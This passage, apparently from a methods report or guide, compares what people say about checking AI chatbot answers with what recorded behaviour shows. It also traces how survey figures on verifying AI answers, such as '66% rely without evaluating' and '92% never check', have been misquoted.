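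That result is weaker evidence of misreporting than it may seem. The survey asked about school work, where students may be more careful, but most of the tasks were not school work. It also asked how often they verified, while the 48% is the share who did so at least once. A study of 102 people would also miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time.

The evidence on authors is clearer. When asked how often they checked an author's qualifications, the students gave an average answer of 2.8, a little below the middle of the scale. In the sessions, about 10% mentioned an author or the author's credentials, and none of them verified either. Some said, while looking at a page, that they ought to find out who had written it. This suggests that students overstated how often they checked qualifications, but we can't tell which of them answered most accurately, because there was no difference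 in checking to compare with their answers.

### When averages and individuals diverge

The largest body of evidence comparing what people say with what they do is about their use of phones and other media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons of reported and logged use, 49 of them about phones, from 44 studies. The average correlation was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). People who said they used a device more tended to use it more, but their reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38²).

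Parry and colleagues also compared average reported use with average logged use in 49 cases. The reported average was too high in 23 cases, too low in 23, and within 5% of the logged average in only three. Overall, reported use was 21% higher than logged use, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 54% higher. The studies show that individual reports are often inaccurate, but they don't establish that people generally overstate their media use.

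One unusual study of 45 people shows the opposite combination. Its participants reported an average of 73 minutes of use, while the logs showed four, overstating the amount by a factor of 18. Yet the correlation was 0.87, the highest of the 66, so their answers were an excellent guide to who used the device more.

If reports of checking were about as accurate as reports of media use, they would still be somewhat useful. Suppose 40% of people say they check, the record shows a check for 40%, and the correlation is 0.38. The record would then show a check for about 63% of those who say they check and 25% of the others. But none of the 66 comparisons concerned checking, and people may be more eager to say they check than to say they spend time on their phones. Logs also capture phone use more completely than checks.

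### How 199 people checked and what they said about it

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest to a paired study of checking AI answers, because its browser extension recorded the pages that participants opened during the task. The 199 participants worked on six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the wrong answer was Venezuela. Participants could message the chatbot, press a web search button or use any other source.

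After the last question, participants explained in their own words how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. The researchers sorted these accounts into three groups. The table shows, for each group, on how many questions people opened a page other than an AI tool or AI summary.

| | Always | Sometimes | Never, or no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accounts | 33 always check | 115 check under certain conditions | 51 do not mention checking |
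| Pages opened | 82 for all six questions | 54 for one to five questions | 63 for none |

Yazan and colleagues say that the three groups in people's accounts of their checking fit the finding that checking depends on the person. But most people described their checking as conditional, while most opened pages either for every question or for none. Only 54 people opened pages for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 who described their checking as conditional must have opened pages for every question or for none. At least 49 of the 82 who opened pages for every question did not say that they always check.

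We can't tell from the totals how well each person's account matched their behaviour. If we take "always" to mean checking all six questions, "conditional" to mean checking one to five, and no mention of checking to mean checking none, anywhere from none to 138 of the 199 accounts (69%) could match. A three-by-three table of participants' accounts against their behaviour would show how many did.

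The all-or-nothing pattern is far too strong to be chance. Participants opened a non-AI page for about 55% of the questions. If each person's chance of doing so had been 55% every time, about seven people would have opened pages for all six questions or for none, but 145 did. The share of people who opened no such page was between 44% and 46% for every question, so the question made almost no difference. People were also no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong.

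In a statistical model of these visits, Yazan and colleagues found large differences between people and none between questions. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other pages. The researchers measured this trust after the experiment, though they treat it as an attitude people already had. Some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just looked up the answers and found that half were wrong.

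### Whether the accounts contradict the behaviour

Someone who checks only under certain conditions will behave the same way every time if the conditions don't change. All six questions were about obscure facts, and participants' average familiarity with the topics was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who checks answers on unfamiliar subjects could therefore have checked all six. Each question was worth only 10 pence, so someone who checks only when a lot is at stake could have checked none. Both could truthfully say that they check only under certain conditions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check.

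The data offer some evidence that people check selectively. They were more likely to open a non-AI page when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. The odds were about 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of perceived difficulty. A better test would include familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and small and large stakes, to show whether people who say they check under certain conditions do so.

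The survey in *When Should I Trust This?* seems to conflict more sharply with the experiment. About 95% of its respondents said they verified answers some but not all of the time, while only 27% of the experiment's participants opened pages for some but not all questions. But the two studies covered different people and periods, and the survey included discussing answers with friends as well as looking them up. Someone who checks every medical answer and no film recommendations would fall among the 95% in the survey, but could easily open pages for all or none of the questions in an experiment with six similar ones.

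### Limits of the comparison

Participants were explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, not how often they checked its answers, so the 51 who did not mention checking may still have checked. Some of the 33 who did mention it may have been describing what they always do, and others what they did in the experiment.

The share of people recorded as never checking also depends on what counts as a check. Of the 63 people who opened no non-AI page, eight visited another AI source, 29 only sent messages to the experiment's own chatbot, and 26 did neither. The share who never checked is therefore 32% if only non-AI pages count, 28% if other AI sources count too, and 13% if messages to the chatbot also count. Pressing the web search button opened a page of Google results, so a single click could count as a visit. Only 1% of the non-AI pages people opened were links the chatbot had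 provided, so a study that counted only clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of these visits.

Opening more non-AI pages was not associated with more correct answers. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants were anchored to the chatbot's answer and accepted it as soon as one other source agreed. Several questions also had misleading answers on the web, so people could search carefully and still answer incorrectly.

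Who took part may matter even more. Most people left the study after the introduction, and the researchers attribute this to the extension. People who refuse tracking may check more or less than others, and nobody has data on those who left. Participants could also delete addresses from the record, and some may have avoided tracking by using a separate browser window.

The researchers also excluded 32 of the 231 people who provided data. Some had failed attention checks. Others had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, or had given nearly identical ratings throughout without using any source. These rules remove careless participants, but they may also remove people who accept whatever a chatbot tells them. If none of the 32 opened a non-AI page, including them would raise the share of participants who never opened one from 32% to 41%.

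### Asking about each answer as well

According to Yazan and colleagues, an earlier experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues (2024) relied on participants to report whether they had used other sources. A yes or no answer doesn't show whether someone glanced at one page or read ten. Yazan and colleagues considered asking after each question but decided against it because it could tire participants and some might not disclose their sources.

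The extension measured page visits better than the question did, but using both would have produced 1,194 pairs of statements and records, one for each answer a participant saw. The researchers could then have calculated the gap and the agreement directly. Asking people about sources after the first question might prompt them to look up the second. To measure this effect, the researchers could have asked only a random half of the participants about sources and compared the two halves' page visits.

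### What chat histories can and cannot confirm

The data donation study by Cheng and colleagues is a true paired study, but it does not measure checking. It distinguishes eight uses of AI. In four, people ask the chatbot for a judgement, a decision or a finished message, as in "Am I being unreasonable?" In the other four, they ask for help working the problem out themselves, for example by asking how different people might see it.

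The 52 participants first ranked eight uses of AI by frequency, then donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained 140,834 messages. A language model sorted the messages by use. Only 12 people had correctly named their most frequent use. Random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers.

People tended to understate how often they asked the chatbot for a judgement or decision. When this was among their three most frequent uses, they ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for uses in which people work things out themselves. Across the group, having the chatbot make a decision came third in people's own rankings but first in their chat histories.

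Participants had answered questions about the past six months, but some of their message histories went back to 2022. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the last six months of messages and got the same 49% and 19%, so the difference in time periods doesn't explain the result.

Participants' reports might differ from the language model's count because participants understood the eight uses differently from how the model applied them, even though the researchers described the uses in plain words. In a test sample, the model's labels matched those of each of two human experts on just under three-quarters of the messages. After seeing the analysis, 92% of participants said it reflected their use accurately, but they had no other count to compare it with. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

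The sample was also selective. Of the 932 people who started the initial survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. If people also remember handling AI answers more carefully than they did, they will overstate how much they check. Chat histories could not confirm this because they leave out most checks made outside the chat.

### Few studies of checking AI answers

A brief search found no study that reports both how often people say they check AI answers and how often they were observed doing so, for the same people, acts and period. Each study it found lacks at least one part of that comparison. The search did not look separately at students, clinicians and programmers, so it may have missed studies that have every part.

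*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* combines questionnaires with observation of ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue, and who used an AI agent to analyse their own data. Nine of them had earlier described their usual work to the researchers, and the accounts the researchers gathered often included comparing computed results with the tissue images. When they used the agent, all ten inspected images to assess its work. Four also left the agent to use a separate image viewer, 17 times in total. For this kind of check, what the scientists said about their usual work matched what they did with AI. But the study can't give a reliable rate of checking, because it had only ten participants and they knew they were being watched.

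The same paper describes a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers reviewed their coding sessions and labelled what they had been doing. On average, they spent 22.4% of the time thinking about and verifying suggestions from Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Reviewing the session helps people remember what they did, and the labels can include checks made mentally. But the labels are still self-reports, so the 22.4% is not an independent test of what programmers say. The paper also describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. This measures how much the AI influenced them, but not whether they describe their own checking accurately.

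Repeating a survey does not solve the problem either. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves about solving problems with AI, and measured their ability to verify answers only by self-report. Three waves can show whether people's claims change, but if everyone overstates their ability by the same amount each time, the trend will not show it. The researchers suggest giving people deliberately wrong AI solutions to see whether they find the errors.

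### Running a paired study

A paired study of checking should record behaviour first and ask about it afterwards, so that the questions don't influence the behaviour. Preferably, both should happen on the same day. The questions should cover exactly the acts the software can record. Even a simple yes-or-no comparison needs a fairly large sample. In the example with 200 people, the margin of error is about 9 points for the gap and about 0.13 for kappa. Reducing the margin for the gap to 5 points would take about 710 people.

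Recording more answers from the same people is a poor substitute for recruiting more people. Most participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment treated all six questions alike, so its 1,194 answers estimate the overall rate of checking only about as precisely as 250 answers from different people would.

If participants estimate what share of answers they checked, researchers can subtract the observed share from the claimed share for each person. They should report how widely these differences vary as well as their average. Suppose the average difference is 20 points and the standard deviation is 25 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them will lie between −29 and 69 points. Subtracting 20 points from everyone's estimate would correct the group's average but leave many of them badly wrong.

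Researchers can also ask people about conflicts between what they say and what the record shows. Suppose 70 people, like Victor, say they checked but left no trace in the record. Researchers interview a random half of them, and 40% can point to a search on their phone or an email to a colleague. That implies about 28 real checks among the 70. They also interview half of the 30 people in Amina's position and find that a third had opened the page for another reason, which implies that ten of the 30 records are false.

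The corrected number of people who checked is 80 + 28 − 10 = 98, or 49%. The gap falls from 20 points to 11, agreement rises from 50% to 69%, and kappa rises from 0.04 to 0.38. (This counts the emails as checks, so the original question would have to cover colleagues as well as web pages.)

However, investigating only the conflicts can increase the agreement but never reduce it. Some of the 50 people whose answer and record both show a check may have opened the page for another reason and misremembered why. Some of the 50 with no check in either source may have looked something up on their phones and forgotten. The researchers therefore need to interview people from all four groups, without telling them beforehand whether their answers matched the record.

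## Judging a published figure on how many people check

Most published figures on checking describe either what people say or what they do, because few studies record both. Other writers then repeat the figures without the details readers need to interpret them.

Suppose Grace, who trains staff at an insurance company, wants a figure for a slide about checking AI answers. She finds claims that 33% of people regularly open the sources of AI answers, that 92% of people never check AI answers, and that 66% of employees trust AI output without checking it. All three seem to come from real surveys, but only the first claim is close to what the researchers asked.

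### Six questions to ask

Grace should trace each figure to the people who collected the data, then answer these questions:

1. What exactly did people answer, or what event did the software record? The wording is often in a chart or an appendix. If people chose from a scale, she needs the percentage for each option, because a headline figure may combine several.
2. What is the figure a percentage of: people, answers, visits or conversations?
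3. Who took part? A figure for "people" may cover only those who use AI, live in one country or passed a screening question.
4. What period does it cover? "Have you ever", "in the past week" and "do you usually" can give very different results.
5. What counted as a check?
6. Who paid, and what do they sell? A commercial interest doesn't make a figure wrong, but it may explain why that figure reached the headline.

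She can then write the sentence her answers support and compare it with the one she found. If she can't find the original question, she should leave the figure off the slide.

### A third of people and one visit in a hundred

The 33% comes from the Reuters Institute's survey of about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, run between 5 June and 15 July 2025. Across the six countries, 33% of people who had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

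Only 54% of respondents said they had seen such an answer, so the 33% amounts to about 18% of everyone in the survey. Another 19% didn't know whether they had seen one. In France, 29% reported seeing one, although as far as the researchers knew, Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews there. Some may have used another search engine, and others may have mistaken an ordinary result for an AI answer.

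According to the Reuters Institute, the National Center for AI in Society in Denmark funded the report, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation provides core funding for the wider project. Neither has an obvious reason to want a high figure. But the question was about clicking, and people click to read more about a subject as well as to check an answer.

The researchers warn that people may not do what they say they do. But they describe their results as "broadly in line" with web-tracking data, and cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Both studies suggest that most people don't click regularly. But 33% is a share of people and 1% is a share of visits, so comparing them requires a calculation.

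Assume that both figures describe the same people, and that everyone makes the same number of visits. Those who say they always or often click then account for 33% of the visits. Even if nobody else ever clicked, the share of their own visits in which they clicked could be no higher than

0.01 / 0.33 ≈ 0.03, or 3%

With roughly 24 such visits each that month, the frequent clickers would have averaged less than one click. If people who say "sometimes" click half as often as the frequent clickers, the limit falls to about 1.9%.

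The assumption is certainly wrong in some ways. The table shows how far different errors could raise the 3% limit. The assumptions in the table are invented, except for the 8% figure, which is how often people in Pew's study clicked an ordinary result on visits to pages with a summary.

| What might differ | Assumption | Highest possible click rate for frequent clickers |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Pew's 1% was really 1.5% | 4.5% |
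| Countries | Only 20% of Americans would say "always" or "often" | 5% |
| Missed clicks | Pew detected half of the clicks | 6% |
| Heavy searchers | Frequent clickers search less than others and make only 10% of the visits | 10% |
| What people counted | They included clicks on ordinary results | 27% |

These errors can also combine. If Pew detected half of the clicks and the frequent clickers made 10% of the visits, the limit would be 20%.

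Pew also collected its data earlier, in March 2025, at least two months before the survey began. Google may have changed how it displayed links in the meantime, but the limit would rise to 30% only if people clicked ten times as often.

Alternatively, "often" may have meant quite rarely, such as once every few weeks, in which case the 33% and the 1% could both be accurate.

The comparison therefore doesn't prove that people exaggerate, but it does show that Grace can't treat the 33% as the share of AI answers whose sources people open. If "often" meant half the time, the people who said they always or often click would alone have clicked in 16.5% of all visits, more than 16 times Pew's rate. She could write: "In mid-2025, a third of people in six countries who had recently seen AI answers in search said they always or often click the links."

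Pew's figure can also change meaning when others repeat it. PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users* correctly gives it as 1% of visits. The Decoder's headline, *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, gives it as a share of users, but the share of users who click at least once in a month could be about 21%.

### How "not always" became "never"

The 92% figure appears in AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), a post that promotes a quiz about trust in AI. According to the post, an unnamed 2025 report found that 92% of AI users "never fact-check" the answers they receive. Grace can't answer any of her six questions from the post.

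The figure probably comes from *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025), a survey of US adults for the website Exploding Topics. In it, 7.71% of respondents said they always follow the links in Google's AI Overviews, so 92.29% did not say this. The year and the percentage both fit, but the match isn't certain because the figure has no named source.

Exit78's *The Quiet Problem With AI*, a blog post, contains what looks like an intermediate version of the claim. It mentions a 2025 survey of web users, also unnamed, in which about 8% "consistently check AI-generated answers for accuracy". The author of the quiz post may never have read it, but together the versions show how the meaning could have changed:

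| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7.71% always follow the links in AI Overviews (Martin's result) | |
| "Only 8% Always Check Sources" (Martin's headline) | Following a link became checking a source |
| About 8% consistently check AI answers for accuracy (Exit78) | Google's summaries became AI answers in general |
| 92% never fact-check AI answers (AI Reliance Test) | Everyone who doesn't always check became someone who never checks |

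The last change is the most serious. The 92% includes the 10.97% who said they usually follow the links. More than 40% of all respondents said they rarely or never do, and the rest of the 92%, at most about 41% of respondents, fall somewhere in between. So even if following links were the only way to check an answer, the survey would not show that 92% never check.

National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports that 17.4% of AI users in an April 2026 survey said they always verify AI information, while about 12% said they rarely or never do. Counting everyone who doesn't always verify as someone who never does would wrongly put the second figure at 82.6%.

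The survey by Exploding Topics has other weaknesses. Of its 1,115 respondents, only the 1,027 who said they had noticed an increase in AI-generated content answered the remaining questions, so the 7.71% is about 80 people. Of those who always follow the links, 62.82% also said they always trust AI Overviews, compared with 1.96% of those who never follow them. The Reuters Institute found a similar pattern. Many of these clicks may therefore not be checks. Some respondents may also have chosen "always" for both questions without much thought. Even the original 8% may therefore overestimate how many people always check.

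Exploding Topics belongs to Semrush, which sells a tool for tracking how often AI systems mention a brand, and Martin promotes that tool in the article. Companies have more reason to buy it if few readers click through to their websites. The article's headline also calls 82% of people skeptical of AI, but that figure includes the 61.17% who said they sometimes trust AI Overviews. Those people could just as easily count as partly trusting.

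People may overstate their checking, so the true share who never check may well be higher than surveys suggest, but that doesn't make it 92%. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, which recorded the pages people opened, 32% opened no page outside AI tools and summaries for any of the six questions. The task was artificial, but a claim that nearly everyone never checks would need much better evidence than a misquoted survey.

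Grace could write, "In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 US adults, 8% said they always follow the links in Google's AI summaries." If she wants a figure for checking in general, she needs a different survey.

### What 66% of employees admitted

The third figure comes from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. One of its questions for employees began "At your work, how often have you…" and one of the items that followed was "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". The answers were:

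- never: 34%
- rarely: 24%
- sometimes, often or very often: 42%

The 66% is everyone who did not answer "never", including people who have relied on unevaluated output only once. The question didn't specify a time period, so that one occasion could have been years ago. More than a third of the 66% said they rely on unevaluated output rarely.

The wording has changed as others have repeated the figure:

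- Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* keeps the meaning. It reports that 66% "have used AI output in their work without evaluating it".
- The survey report's own executive summary describes two in three employees as "relying on AI output", which could mean that they do so all the time.
- In the press release, the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, many people simply "rely" on AI output without evaluating its accuracy.
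- TechInformed, a trade publication, replaces evaluating with checking. It reports that many employees rely on AI output "without checking its accuracy (66%)".
- The academic paper *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports that 66% of employees "trust LLM outputs without checking them". LLMs are the language models behind chatbots, but the employees in the survey also used other kinds of AI, such as voice assistants and image generators.
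- Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust*, an article for Euronews, writes that most employees "admit they don't fact-check its results" before using them at work.

Most of these versions describe something people have done at least once as something they generally do. Suppose every employee accepts a random 5% of AI outputs without evaluating them and evaluates the rest. After 21 outputs, the chance that an employee has evaluated all of them is 0.95²¹, or about 34%. The other 66% have accepted at least one without evaluating it, so the survey's result would fit a workforce that evaluates nearly everything. It would also fit one in which 66% of people never evaluate anything and the rest always do.

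Another question in the same survey rules out the second possibility, at least if people answered honestly. When asked how often they "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it", 56% said most of the time or always, 40% said rarely or sometimes, and 4% said never. The headline "96% of employees verify AI output" would be as misleading as the 66% paraphrases, because it would count people who rarely verify.

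If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% (66% + 56% − 100%) said both that they usually or always verify AI output and that they have relied on it without evaluating it. They may verify it most of the time but occasionally fail to.

The results for employees with AI training show why the two kinds of question should be interpreted separately. These employees were more likely than others to report inappropriate or complacent use, which includes relying on unevaluated output (63% against 46%). But they were also more likely to say they regularly engage critically with AI, for example by verifying its output (53% against 40%), so an employer who looked only at the first comparison might cancel a useful course. People who use AI more have more chances to do both, although Gillespie and colleagues found that the difference in complacent use remained after they accounted for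 frequency of use.

Replacing "evaluating" with "checking" also changes the meaning. An employee who reads an answer and finds it sensible has evaluated it, but hasn't compared it with another source. So although the paraphrases exaggerate how regularly employees skip evaluation, they may understate how many have ever used AI output without an independent check, which could be well above 66%.

Gillespie and colleagues add that social desirability bias may have led people to underreport careless use, even though the survey was anonymous. The same bias would raise the share who say they usually or always verify, which was 56%. Nobody compared the answers with records of what employees did.

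The questions about careless use seem to cover only the 73% of employees who use AI at work. If so, the 66% is about 48% of all employees (0.66 × 0.73). The survey took place between November 2024 and January 2025, so it can't show how employees use today's AI systems.

The consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne paid for the research, which the university's team conducted independently. The report recommends training and rules for the use of AI, and consulting firms can profit from advising on both. That is a reason to read the questions closely, but the charts give the full answers, so readers can see what the 66% includes.

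Grace could write, "In a survey of employees in 47 countries, two-thirds of those who use AI at work said they had relied on its output at least once without evaluating it." The 56% is more relevant to a slide about how often staff check, provided she describes it as self-reported.

### What each kind of evidence can support

The table shows whether each kind of evidence is likely to give too high or too low an estimate of how often people check, though individual studies can differ. The last column gives the strongest claim that a typical study supports, with letters in place of its results.

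| Evidence | Likely error as an estimate of checking | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question about how often people check | Too high, by an unknown amount | "X% of these people say they often check." |
| Survey question about ever accepting an unchecked answer | Too few people admit it, but the result doesn't show how often they do it | "X% say they have done this at least once." |
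| Survey question about the last answer | Probably too high | "X% say they compared their last AI answer with another source." |
| List experiment or randomized response | Either way, with a wide margin of error | "An estimated X% checked their last answer, give or take Y points." |
| Conversation log | Usually too low, because it misses checks outside the chat | "Users questioned or tested an answer in X% of these conversations." |
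| Record of clicks on cited links | Usually too low, although some clicks aren't checks | "People opened a cited link in X% of visits." |
| Experiment with set tasks | Either way, depending on the stakes and the number of errors | "In this task, people who saw source links checked X points more often than people who did not." |
| Think-aloud session | Probably too high for visible checks | "Some people gave this reason for accepting an answer unchecked." |
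| Paired study | Depends on which checks the record misses | "The record showed a check for X% of those who said they checked and Y% of those who said they did not." |
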